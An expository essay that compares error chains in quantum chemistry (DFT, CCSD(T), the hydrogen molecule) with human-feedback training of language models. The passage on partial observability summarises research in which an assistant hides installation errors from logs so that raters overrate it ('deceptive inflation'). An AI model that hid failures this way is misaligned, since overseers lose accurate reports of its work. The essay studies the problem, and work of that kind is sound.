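# Chains of imperfect references in quantum chemistry and in human feedback

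## The two chains and what each level stands for

Quantum chemistry computes the properties of molecules and materials from the laws of quantum mechanics. Exact calculations take too much computing time for all but the smallest molecules, so chemists use a chain of approximations. The fastest are machine-learned potentials, which predict energies after training on results from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum method that requires a moderate amount of computation. Chemists check DFT against CCSD(T), a method that requires more computation, and check CCSD(T) against laboratory measurements.

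AI developers rely on a similar chain when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The developer hopes the choices stand in for what people would value after careful thought.

A chemist can say roughly how wrong each level of the quantum chain is. Whether anyone can do the same for a reward model, the people whose choices trained it, or a considered judgement depends on what evidence about error is available for each chain. That evidence depends first on each level's inputs and outputs.

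Three terms apply to both chains. A *reference level* is a method or judge whose outputs people treat as correct when they train or test the level below. The *link error* is the measured difference between a level and the one directly above it. The *target quantity* lies at the far end of the chain. For the chemist it is an energy or measurable property, and for the developer it is considered values.

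### The quantum chain

All the computed levels approximate solutions of one equation, the Schrödinger equation, HΨ = EΨ. H adds up the energies of the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from one another. The wavefunction Ψ describes all the electrons jointly, and E is the energy. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so chemists usually hold them still and solve for the electrons alone, which is called the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Everything in H is known, but the computation needed to solve the equation grows exponentially with the number of electrons, as Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*.

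A machine-learned potential predicts the energy from the position and element of each atom, without modelling the electrons. *BLIPs* (2025) notes that the energy depends only on these inputs when the nuclei are held fixed. The forces are the negative gradient of this energy, F = −∇E, and a simulation uses them to move the atoms. Most potentials compute the total energy as a sum of one contribution per atom, each of which depends on the neighbours within a cutoff distance. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) attributes to this sum the fact that computation typically grows linearly with the number of atoms.

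Such a model gets most of what it captures about chemical bonds from the calculations behind its training data. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) describes this as a basic difference from most machine learning models, which learn from data whose underlying laws are unknown or don't exist. A potential is a fast substitute for an equation that physicists have written down in full, whereas a reward model has no known equation to approximate.

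DFT supplies most of the training data. It replaces the wavefunction, which depends on the coordinates of every electron, with the electron density, which depends only on a point in space. This replacement is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one piece, the exchange-correlation functional, which gives the energy due to the electrons' subtler quantum interactions for a given density. Luise and colleagues count hundreds of approximations to it, which chemists arrange by their ingredients on a scale called Jacob's ladder. So "DFT" refers to a family of reference levels, and two potentials trained on "DFT data" may have learned from different ones.

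Methods that keep the wavefunction have two separate truncations. One is the *basis set*, the set of simple functions, usually centred on the atoms, that a program adds together to build each orbital, the cloud that an electron occupies. A small set describes the orbitals only coarsely, and a large one takes a lot of computing time, so chemists often run calculations with two sizes of set and extrapolate to an infinite one. Ehlert, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Chemistry Collection*, do this for parts of the energy with the formula E(L) = E∞ + A/L^α, where L labels the size of the basis set and α is a preset constant. They can then solve for A and the limit E∞ from two calculations.

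The other truncation concerns how electrons avoid one another. The simplest wavefunction method, Hartree–Fock, puts the electrons into a single set of orbitals and accounts only for the average repulsion between them. In reality, each electron's motion depends on where the others are at that moment. To describe this, chemists mix in arrangements in which one, two, three or more electrons have moved up into empty orbitals. Each such move is called an *excitation*. Full configuration interaction includes every possible excitation and is exact for its basis set. *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?* (Dral, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard map of the field, the Pople diagram, with basis set along one axis and excitations along the other. The exact answer is at the corner where neither is truncated.

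CCSD(T) goes far along the axis of excitations. It is a coupled-cluster method, so it writes the wavefunction as Ψ = exp(T)Φ, where Φ is the Hartree–Fock starting point and T collects the excitations, here singles and doubles (the "SD" in the name). The exponential also generates products of these excitations, which describe cases such as four electrons moving as two independent pairs without extra terms in T. These products don't capture three electrons moving together, so the "(T)" adds an estimate of that effect, computed as a small correction. Chemists often call CCSD(T) the gold standard of the field, a label that *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)* (2025) repeats. It is less reliable for molecules in which several arrangements of the electrons matter about equally, because the correction is then no longer small.

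Diffusion Monte Carlo (DMC) is another highly accurate method. It solves the Schrödinger equation by random sampling and makes different approximations from CCSD(T), so chemists can use it as a check at about the same level of the chain.

Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) list representative growth rates for these methods in *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?*. DFT grows as N³, CCSD as N⁶ and CCSD(T) as N⁷, where N is the size of the system. Doubling the size of a molecule thus doubles the computation for a machine-learned potential, but multiplies it by about 8 for DFT and about 128 for CCSD(T). Full configuration interaction grows roughly as 4^N, where N is now the number of basis functions, which is about a trillion at 20 functions and a trillion trillion at 40. The real figures vary with the program and, for DFT, with the functional, but the order of the levels is clear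 enough. In an example from *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)*, an optimised CCSD(T) program needed about two hours on 90,000 processors for a system of 1,020 basis functions.

Chemists state errors in kilocalories or kilojoules per mole, where a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules and 1 kcal/mol equals about 4.2 kJ/mol. An error of about 1 kcal/mol is called *chemical accuracy*. Separating the small hydrocarbon isopentane into atoms takes 1,560 kcal/mol according to Ehlert and colleagues, so chemical accuracy there requires an error of less than one part in a thousand. The standard matters in practice because, at room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five.

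Experiment is at the top of the chemistry chain. Chemists can measure the heat a reaction gives off, or the light a molecule absorbs, and work back to energies. For comparison with theory they often use the total atomisation energy, the energy needed to break a gas-phase molecule into its atoms. This is a hard test because every bond is broken, so errors in the molecule and in its fragments have little chance to cancel.

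A computed energy is still not quite what a laboratory measures. Real molecules vibrate even at absolute zero, relativity affects their electrons, and their nuclei are not perfectly still. Ehlert and colleagues leave these effects out of their reference values and list the corrections a chemist must add before comparing those values with experiment.

The top level is also partly theoretical. The Active Thermochemical Tables, a standard source for such energies, combine all available measurements with high-level theory in one network and solve it as a whole. *Coupling between Thermochemical Contributions of Subvalence Correlation...* (Barman, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tables and calculations inform each other. The team behind the tables wanted computed atomisation energies, accurate to 1 kJ/mol (0.24 kcal/mol) or better, for molecules with elements such as silicon and sulfur.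 When a table entry relies on calculations of this kind, its agreement with another calculation is weaker evidence than agreement with a measurement alone would be.

### The feedback chain

The human chain starts from a comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The rater, the person who compares or scores the outputs, prefers the answer with Ramaphosa. In the pairwise form that a reward model learns from, the rater's judgement is reduced to which answer the rater preferred.

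To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs the score r. Developers commonly build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number, then tune it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

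The formula uses only differences between scores, so the data cannot fix their zero point. The zero point for energies is also partly a matter of choice, because chemists work with differences too, but they can measure every molecule from the same kind of zero, its separated atoms. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt would not change any predicted choice. The comparisons therefore cannot show that a medical answer with a score of 3 is better than a poem with a score of 2.

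The unit of reward is also looser than a kilocalorie, which is the same in every laboratory. One point of reward is the gap in quality at which raters favour one answer over another by odds of about 2.7 to 1, so if more erratic raters judged the same two answers, the fitted gap would shrink. This scale has no obvious counterpart to chemical accuracy, which is one reason to express link errors in this chain as rates of agreement.

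The rater is the level above the reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the standard procedure assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the choices of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They grant that this is a fair approximation when one answer is clearly better. It is much less safe for questions of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may form an opinion on the spot, or have none and choose an answer anyway.

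A developer can check ordinary raters against better-placed judges, such as specialists or people with more time and access to sources. Like CCSD(T) energies, these judgements take more resources to obtain, and there are fewer of them. They are still the judgements of particular people at a particular time. The target quantity is *considered values*, meaning what people would endorse after enough information, time and reflection. Whether the phrase refers to anything definite is disputed. No instrument measures considered values, and nobody has written down an equation for them.

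### Scatter, bias and an unclear target

An answer can miss its target in ways that call for different remedies. The terms for distinguishing these ways come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a reference work on the science of measurement by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

*Random error*, or scatter, is the part of the error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. JCGM notes that its average is generally taken to be zero, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. A rater shows scatter when they pick A in the morning and B in the afternoon for reasons unrelated to the answers.

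*Systematic error* stays constant or changes predictably when a measurement is repeated. *Bias*, in JCGM's usage, is an estimate of that error. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, but JCGM notes that a correction can compensate for one of known size. If raters tend to favour whichever answer comes first, a thousand more raters will repeat the tendency, but showing B first half of the time will cancel it.

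DFT errors are almost entirely systematic. The same program with the same settings gives practically the same energy for a molecule each time, whether or not that energy is correct. The error differs from one molecule to the next, so a plot over many molecules may look like random scatter, but rerunning the calculations would not reduce it. Diffusion Monte Carlo does have random scatter from its sampling, in addition to any bias from its approximations.

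The remaining source of trouble is the target itself. Metrologists call the quantity that someone intends to measure the *measurand*. In JCGM's example, someone wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but the room is at 23 °C, which a correction for expansion can fix. If the request were for "the length of the rod" with no temperature, many lengths would satisfy it, and using a better ruler would not settle which one was meant. JCGM calls the component of uncertainty "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand" *definitional uncertainty*. It is the practical lower limit on the uncertainty of any measurement. ISO's draft fourth edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) keeps the concept as "definitional measurement uncertainty".

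When the floor is negligible compared with the other errors, JCGM allows a quantity to be treated as having an "essentially unique" true value. The atomisation energy of a named molecule, in the gas phase and at absolute zero, comes close to having such a value. "The more helpful answer" does not because, as Ghafouri and colleagues observe, one rater may take *helpful* to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Stricter instructions would narrow the range of meanings, but the ratings might then measure something other than what the developer cared about. Considered values are even less precisely defined, because the term does not specify how much information is enough, who presents the arguments, how long the reflection lasts, or whose values count if people still disagree.

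Different patterns of rater behavior can produce the same Bradley–Terry score. Suppose A wins three comparisons in four, which gives it a lead of about 1.1 points. Every rater may mildly prefer A but waver. Three quarters of the raters may always choose A while the rest always choose B, because they read the question differently. Or all the raters may be indifferent, with three in four picking whichever option is shown first, and A always shown first. A developer needs more evidence about the raters to distinguish these cases.

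### Pairing the levels

The table pairs the levels of the two chains by position. This pairing is a hypothesis, and each row depends on an assumption that evidence could disprove.

| Quantum chemistry | Human feedback | Assumption to test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned potential | Reward model | Both mainly reproduce the labels they learned from, faults included |
| DFT | Ordinary rater's choice | Both supply labels in bulk, with errors regular enough to study |
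| CCSD(T) or DMC | Judgement by a better-informed or slower judge | The more expensive answer is closer to the target |
| Experiment, or the exact solution | Considered values | A definite target exists |

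## What theory guarantees about error before anything is measured

When we treat a slower, better-informed judge as the counterpart of CCSD(T), we assume that the answer that takes more work to produce is closer to the target. For some quantum methods, chemists can prove the direction of the error before they compare a result with anything better. For some, they can also prove that a sequence of ever larger calculations ends at the exact answer.

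### Energies that can only err upwards

A molecule's lowest-energy state is its ground state, with energy E₀. A chemist who cannot find the exact wavefunction can guess another one, Ψ, and compute its average energy:

E[Ψ] = ⟨Ψ|H|Ψ⟩ / ⟨Ψ|Ψ⟩

The brackets stand for integrals over all the positions the electrons could take, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of Ψ. The *variational principle* is the theorem that E[Ψ] is never below E₀. This is true because any guess is a mixture of the molecule's exact states, which have energies E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. E[Ψ] is the average of those energies, weighted by how much of each state the guess contains, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them, E₀.

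The chemist therefore knows the sign of the error without knowing E₀. If two guesses give different energies, the lower one is closer to E₀, and a program can improve a guess by adjusting it until the energy stops falling. The principle puts no limit on how far above E₀ the result may be.

Hartree–Fock and full configuration interaction both compute energies by averaging H over a wavefunction. Diffusion Monte Carlo in its usual form, which fixes in advance where the wavefunction changes sign, does the same apart from sampling noise. CCSD(T) does not, because averaging H over the coupled-cluster wavefunction exp(T)Φ would take far too much computation. Programs instead solve a simpler set of equations for the single and double excitations and then add the "(T)" estimate. The resulting energy can fall below E₀, for instance when a bond is stretched until several arrangements of the electrons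 matter about equally.

DFT also loses the guarantee, in its case because the functionals used in practice are approximate. The exact functional obeys a variational principle, and its minimum over all possible densities is E₀. The minimum of an approximate functional may be above or below E₀, so the functional that gives the lower energy is not necessarily the better one.

Even where the principle applies, it covers only total energies, and chemists mostly want differences between them. A reaction energy is the difference between two totals that are each too high, so it can be too high or too low.

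### Convergence along two axes

The second guarantee concerns the two truncations in the Pople diagram, basis set and excitations. As a chemist systematically enlarges the basis set, the energy approaches a limit that depends on the method. Hartree–Fock with an infinite basis set still treats the electrons' repulsion only on average. Along the other axis, the chemist keeps the basis set fixed and adds triple excitations in full, then quadruple ones, and so on. The sequence ends when the excitations include moving all the molecule's electrons at once, which is ten for water. The calculation is then full configuration interaction, and it differs from the exact answer only because the basis set is finite.

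These theorems don't give the remaining distance at any finite stage. Chemists estimate it from how much the last few steps changed the result, assuming later changes will shrink similarly. Approximate DFT has only the basis-set axis. No theorem shows that a functional on a higher rung of Jacob's ladder is closer to the exact one, although higher rungs often do better in tests.

The hydrogen molecule, H₂, is an unusually simple case of convergence. It has two electrons, so single and double excitations include every possible excitation, and only the basis set is left to converge. *From the Kołos-Wolniewicz calculations to the quantum-electrodynamic treatment of the hydrogen molecule* (Puchalski, Moszyński and Komasa, 2023) reviews the history. In 1933 James and Coolidge used 13 functions that depended explicitly on the distance between the electrons, and found −1.173559 hartree for nuclei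 held at a fixed distance. (A hartree is about 627.5 kcal/mol.) A 2008 calculation with 4,800 functions gave −1.174475714 hartree, and a 2010 calculation with about 22,000 functions reached a numerical precision of 10⁻¹⁵ hartree. The 1933 energy was too high, as the variational principle requires, by about 0.6 kcal/mol, which is within chemical accuracy.

### The hydrogen molecule against its measurement

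The dissociation energy of H₂ is the energy of two separate hydrogen atoms minus the energy of the molecule. Theorists can solve the single atom exactly, so only the molecule's energy is uncertain. If a variational calculation puts that energy too high, the dissociation energy comes out too low. For this molecule, the variational principle therefore gives a lower bound on an energy difference.

Spectroscopists state such energies in wavenumbers (cm⁻¹), and 1 kcal/mol is about 350 cm⁻¹. *Ionization and Dissociation Energies of Molecular Hydrogen* (Doran, Roth and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heitler and London's 1927 quantum-mechanical treatment, the first, gave about 18,000 cm⁻¹, half the true value. James and Coolidge later calculated 36,104 ± 105 cm⁻¹, and a measurement soon afterwards gave 36,116 ± 6 cm⁻¹.

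The almost perfect agreement between theory and experiment in 1960 was partly luck. Kołos and Roothaan computed 38,286.9 cm⁻¹ for a version of the quantity with the nuclei held still, and Herzberg and Monfils extrapolated 38,287.0 ± 0.8 cm⁻¹ from their spectra. The 2008 energy corresponds to about 38,293 cm⁻¹, some 6 cm⁻¹ above both.

Kołos and Wolniewicz then added the effects of moving nuclei and of relativity, and obtained a dissociation energy of 36,117.4 cm⁻¹. Herzberg and Monfils had measured 36,113.0 ± 0.3 cm⁻¹. The gap was only about a hundredth of a kcal/mol, but it was more than ten times the stated uncertainty. It was also in the wrong direction, because an imperfect wavefunction should have given a value below the measured one. A better wavefunction could only raise the computed value and widen the gap.

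A disagreement between theory and experiment does not usually show which is wrong. In 1913 Niels Bohr calculated about 21,000 cm⁻¹ for the same quantity and questioned the accuracy of Irving Langmuir's measurement of about 46,000, but both values were far off. In the 1960s the variational principle implied that the experiment was wrong, provided that the program had worked correctly and the extra corrections were sound. Kołos and Wolniewicz checked the program by repeating the calculation in double-precision arithmetic, which carries about twice as many digits, and the gap remained. The corrections were also too small to explain the gap. The correction for moving nuclei preserves the bound, because it is equivalent to calculating the average energy for a guessed wave function of the nuclei and electrons together. The relativistic correction is not guaranteed to preserve the bound, but it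 is only about −0.5 cm⁻¹.

Herzberg measured the spectra again with a larger spectrograph and gas cooled by liquid nitrogen. He reported in *The dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule* (1970) that overlapping lines and low resolution had affected the earlier work more than anyone had suspected. The lines of ordinary H₂ still overlapped, so he could give only bounds for its dissociation energy. He thought the upper bound, 36,118.3 cm⁻¹, was probably close to the true value. For two heavier forms of the molecule, HD and D₂, he obtained values accurate to about 0.4 cm⁻¹ that agreed much better with theory than the old ones had. William Stwalley independently reached a result consistent with the calculation. NIST's *Most Accurate Molecular Quantum Computations to Date Performed* (2006) describes H₂ as the first molecule whose dissociation energy a quantum calculation correctly predicted,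 in 1968.

Nonrelativistic calculations that treat all four particles at once have since given successively higher values, as expected of improving lower bounds. Puchalski and colleagues list 36,091 cm⁻¹ from 1963, 36,114.7 from 1964, 36,118.60 from 1978 and 36,118.79774610 from 2018, with each increase smaller than the one before.

No such theorem was available in a second dispute, in 2018. Cheng, Hussels and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociation Energy of the Hydrogen Molecule at 10⁻⁹ Accuracy*, studied ortho-hydrogen, in which the spins of the two nuclei are parallel. Its lowest state already rotates, so the molecule takes about 118 cm⁻¹ less energy to break. They reported a dissociation energy of 35,999.582894(25) cm⁻¹, where the brackets give the uncertainty in the last digits. The newest calculation differed from this by more than three times the uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues suggested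 that theorists had underestimated how the motion of the nuclei affects the relativistic and quantum-electrodynamic corrections, or that molecular quantum theory had a deeper problem. Pickett, in *Measured Dissociation Energy Doesn't Match Theory*, even mentions a fifth force as a possibility.

The disputed terms were corrections beyond the Schrödinger equation. Theorists compute them as a series in powers of the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, and each power usually contributes much less than the one before. The theoretical error bar comes largely from the first term that hasn't been fully calculated, which theorists have to estimate. Its true value could be above or below the estimate.

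Theorists recomputed the main relativistic correction with a wavefunction that treats electrons and nuclei together, and obtained 35,999.582820(26) cm⁻¹. In *Benchmarking Theory with an Improved Measurement of the Ionization and Dissociation Energies*, Hölsch, Beyer and colleagues (2019) used a different route through the molecule's excited states and measured 35,999.582834(11) cm⁻¹. The two values agree within their uncertainties, and the new measurement was about two standard deviations below the one from 2018. Hölsch and colleagues also note that the excellent agreement between theory and experiment in 2009 was accidental, because the calculation had underestimated one effect.

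Experiment has since become more precise than theory again. Doran and colleagues measured 36,118.0696646(58) cm⁻¹ for para-hydrogen, the non-rotating form, more than five times as precisely as the best calculation. Their value agrees with theory but is close to the upper edge of the theoretical error bar. For HD, Puchalski and colleagues report a small, consistent difference between measured and computed spectral lines that nobody had explained by 2023.

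### What more raters converge to

In human feedback, the closest equivalent to enlarging the basis set is adding raters. The standard error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of raters. If 60% of a population prefers answer A, a random sample of 100 raters will estimate that share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 with about half a point. The estimate converges on the share of that population that picks A under the given instructions and time limit, including the effect of any biases the raters share, just as enlarging the basis set brings a calculation to the limit of one method.

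An eighteenth-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet shows how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the accuracy of each rater. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each of 101 raters independently picks it with probability 0.6. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. The theorem also assumes that raters err independently, which isn't true of raters who share a habit or a misconception.

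In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate a stronger theorem, by Skalse and colleagues, about the values behind the choices. It assumes that raters see everything an AI system did and choose between two courses of action by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the total value of each. Given unlimited comparisons, the choice probabilities determine those values up to an added constant, because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value.

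The theorem depends on the formula correctly describing how people err. Lang and colleagues say that it does not, and use it as an optimistic assumption. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), when people choose by some other rule, the fitted reward is still well defined but may differ from the person's own. With enough data, a developer will estimate the fitted reward very precisely, but that precision does not show whether it matches the person's own.

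### Values and errors in the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the rule of error cannot be learned from a person's behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

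Suppose a rater always picks the more polite answer. She may value politeness and choose well, detest it and get every choice backwards, or want nothing in particular and follow a habit. All three explanations fit every choice she has made or will make, so observing more of her choices cannot show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with a more familiar ambiguity, in which several rewards would lead a perfectly rational agent to act the same way. An observer can resolve that ambiguity by watching the agent in enough different situations.

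When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple. The habit account is among the simplest. They also argue that any realistic account of a person is longer than these degenerate ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. This claim is a conjecture, but the problem of opposite values does not depend on it. Program length also depends on the programming language, so they need to restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages.

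Nobody seriously thinks that raters detest what they choose, and people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, often in agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by saying that people share assumptions about sensible behaviour that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them will be enough.

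The result is more troublesome in mild cases. If raters favour longer answers, they may value the detail, or they may just be impressed by length. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a developer who wants to correct for length has to decide how much of the preference is error. A chemist can find a functional's bias by comparing it with a better method, but a preference dataset contains no better judgement to compare the raters' choices with.

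Later work tries to add information from other sources. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning, and calls the basic problem ill-posed because many rewards yield the same behaviour. It also cites a proof that if an agent acts in sufficiently different environments, the learned reward will work in a new environment even when it is not fully identified. That helps with ambiguity among rewards when the planner is given. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) takes up the separate problem of an unknown planner, asking whether a model of a user's bias can be identified from behaviour at all, and contrasts passive observation with active intervention. Swapping the order of two answers is a simple intervention of this kind, and it can expose an error without assuming anything about the rater's values except that position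 should not matter.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study a different gap, between what an AI system did and what the rater saw. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can discard error messages so that they never appear in the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater must guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. A trusting rater will score the hidden failure too highly, and training will then teach the assistant to hide errors.

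The opposite fault appears in a second example, where a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater suspects that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first fault *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. Their theorem assumes that each course of action always produces the same observations. If training yields a policy that is best by the rater's impressions but not in fact, that policy must show at least one of the two faults compared with a truly best policy that the raters' impressions would not favour.

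They then suppose that the developer knows exactly what the rater believes after each observation. Let G list the true value of every course of action, and let the matrix B contain the rater's beliefs, so that BG lists the expected value of each observation in the rater's eyes. Choices depend only on BG. Another list of values G̃ fits every choice equally well if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with BG′ = 0,

where c is a constant and G′ is a pattern of values that some reward function could produce. Suppose a log reports success whether or not the assistant had switched off the error messages, and the rater thinks the two cases equally likely. Values of 10 and 0 for the two cases give an expected value of 5. So do 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. The choices reveal the average and nothing about the difference, however many raters take part.

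This remaining ambiguity is absent in some cases, such as the example with the long logs. Lang and colleagues prove that when it is absent, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. They also tested a version of training that takes the rater's beliefs into account, using four small cases with a simulated rater. It found the best policy in three cases, while standard training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity remained in that case.

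Knowing a real person's beliefs is much harder, since nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore describes raters as judging a set of features, such as whether the program runs, and adding up their value. It defines "complete" belief models, for which the ambiguity vanishes, and works out which models qualify. The guarantee still requires the developer to know the belief model, and the developer cannot infer it from raters' choices without further assumptions, for much the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann's planner cannot be inferred from choices.

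These results do not provide a variational principle for raters, because a rater in these models may overestimate or underestimate what an assistant achieved. Training on the rater's choices creates a pressure towards overestimates, but this does not bound the true value from above or below.

### Candidates for a second axis

If the number of raters corresponds to the size of the basis set, the counterpart of higher excitations would have to improve each judgement. Giving raters more information is the best-supported candidate. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the end point is a rater who sees everything, which leaves no ambiguity except the constant. The theorem describes only that end point. Because the model allows the rater to hold any beliefs, someone who sees a little more may be misled by it and judge worse than before. The model also keeps the rater's values fixed, so it covers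 ignorance of what the assistant did but not a change of mind about what matters.

Giving people more time to reflect is harder to treat mathematically. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that a person's way of choosing stays the same, and it drops that assumption. It still tries to recover a reward function that the person is learning to pursue. Someone reflecting on a hard question may instead be forming the preference as they go.

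In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei analysed a form of assistance called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. They proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can reach correct answers to a far larger class of problems than the judge could check alone. The theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer and that the judge makes no mistake about the small point on which the debate ends.

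A comparable theorem for reflection would require a definition of a single step and a reason why the steps end. Chemists have both, because a triple excitation is precisely defined and a molecule has a fixed number of electrons. An extra hour of thought is not precisely defined, since its effect depends on what the person reads and whom they talk to. Experiments would have to show whether people's answers settle anyway. Without a theorem, giving raters more time is like moving up Jacob's ladder, in that it is sensible to try but there is no proof that the next step will reduce the error.

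## Consistency checks that need no better reference

A chemist or a developer can sometimes find an error in a reference level without a theorem or a better method, by posing one question in two forms that must have the same answer. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Physics determines which forms are equivalent for molecules, but somebody has to judge that for raters.

### Forces that must sum to zero

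Sliding an isolated molecule to one side, without turning or bending it, does not change its energy. Suppose every atom moves by the same small displacement d. Each force is the negative gradient of the energy, so the energy changes by −(F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N)·d, where F₁ to F_N are the forces on the N atoms. That change must be zero whatever the direction of d, so

F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N = 0.

Chemists call this sum the *net force*. If it were not zero, a molecule alone in empty space would start to accelerate by itself.

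DFT obeys this rule in theory, but DFT programs can break it. They evaluate some integrals on a grid of points, replace others with faster approximations, and stop refining the electron density once the energy has nearly stopped changing. Each shortcut leaves small errors in the forces on the atoms, and these errors may not cancel.

*How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (Kuryla, Berger and colleagues, 2025) examines the net forces in seven datasets used to train machine-learned potentials: ANI-1x, ANI-1xbb, Transition1x, AIMNet2, SPICE, QCML and OMol25. The datasets range from 2 million to 100 million structures. The paper sets a threshold of 1 millielectronvolt per ångström (meV/Å) per atom for the net force, because above it the errors in the individual forces also tend to exceed 1 meV/Å. A force of 1 meV/Å corresponds to an energy change of about 0.023 kcal/mol over one ångström, which is roughly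 the length of a chemical bond.

OMol25, QCML, ANI-1xbb and the part of ANI-1x that used a small basis set had negligible net forces in most or all of their structures. The other datasets did worse. Kuryla and colleagues recomputed the forces for 1,000 random structures from each of these to measure the errors in their individual forces. They kept the original functional and basis set but used finer grids and switched off a common approximation.

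| Dataset | Structures with a net force below the threshold | Root-mean-square change in the forces after recomputation (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x, large basis set | 0.1% | 33.2 |
| Transition1x | 60.8% | 26.9 |
| AIMNet2 | 42.8% | 4.80 |
| SPICE | 98.6% | 1.73 |

A few outliers account for most of the Transition1x figure, which falls to 4.01 without them. In ANI-1x the errors affect most of the data, even though the larger basis set was supposed to make these labels better.

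General-purpose potentials typically reproduce DFT forces to within tens of meV/Å, and the best to within about 10. A test against the large-basis ANI-1x labels can't show that a model is accurate to 10 meV/Å, because the labels themselves are off by three times as much.

The net force is also useful for finding gross failures. Kuryla and colleagues found errors in individual forces of tens of thousands of meV/Å among the SPICE structures with the largest net forces. Large errors often occurred in molecules with bromine or iodine.

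### What a zero sum leaves open

A small net force does not guarantee that the individual forces are accurate, because their errors can cancel. If the force on one atom is 5 meV/Å too high and the force on another is 5 meV/Å too low, the sum is still right. Kuryla and colleagues found many structures with net forces well below the threshold and individual errors above 1 meV/Å. For example, the approximation they switched off caused large net forces in older versions of the program ORCA. In a recent version the net forces are negligible, but part of the error remains, because switching the approximation on still changes individual forces by up to several meV/Å.

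The test also doesn't measure the quality of the method. Any energy that depends only on the atoms' positions relative to one another gives a net force of zero, if the program computes it precisely. A calculation with a poor functional or a coarse basis set can therefore pass, and so can a badly trained potential that computes the energy from the distances between atoms. The recomputed forces have the same limit, since they keep the original functional and basis set. They show how precisely a program carried out its method, but the error relative to the exact answer could be much larger than the numerical error they reveal.

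Chemists now run the test routinely. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) applies it to all 164,600 structures in its data and concludes that numerical noise did not affect the labels. Small net forces make that likely but don't prove it, because errors can cancel.

Numerical errors may do less harm in training than in testing. Sahoo, Maraschin and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces*, built a dataset of 7.8 million DFT calculations on surfaces in contact with liquids. When they repeated some calculations with a stricter stopping rule, they found that the errors in the original forces were strongly correlated with the net force, so they discarded every structure with a net force above 1,000 meV/Å in total. To their surprise, models trained on the unfiltered data could still predict the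 forces from the stricter calculations. *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) also reports that models trained on low-precision labels generally had smaller errors when tested on high-precision labels than on low-precision ones.

This is probably because numerical errors vary irregularly from one structure to the next, so a smooth model cannot fit them and partly averages them out. The error of a functional changes more regularly with the structure, so a model can learn it. If so, the net-force test mostly detects errors that training would have reduced anyway and misses the ones that a potential learns.

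### Asking the same rater again

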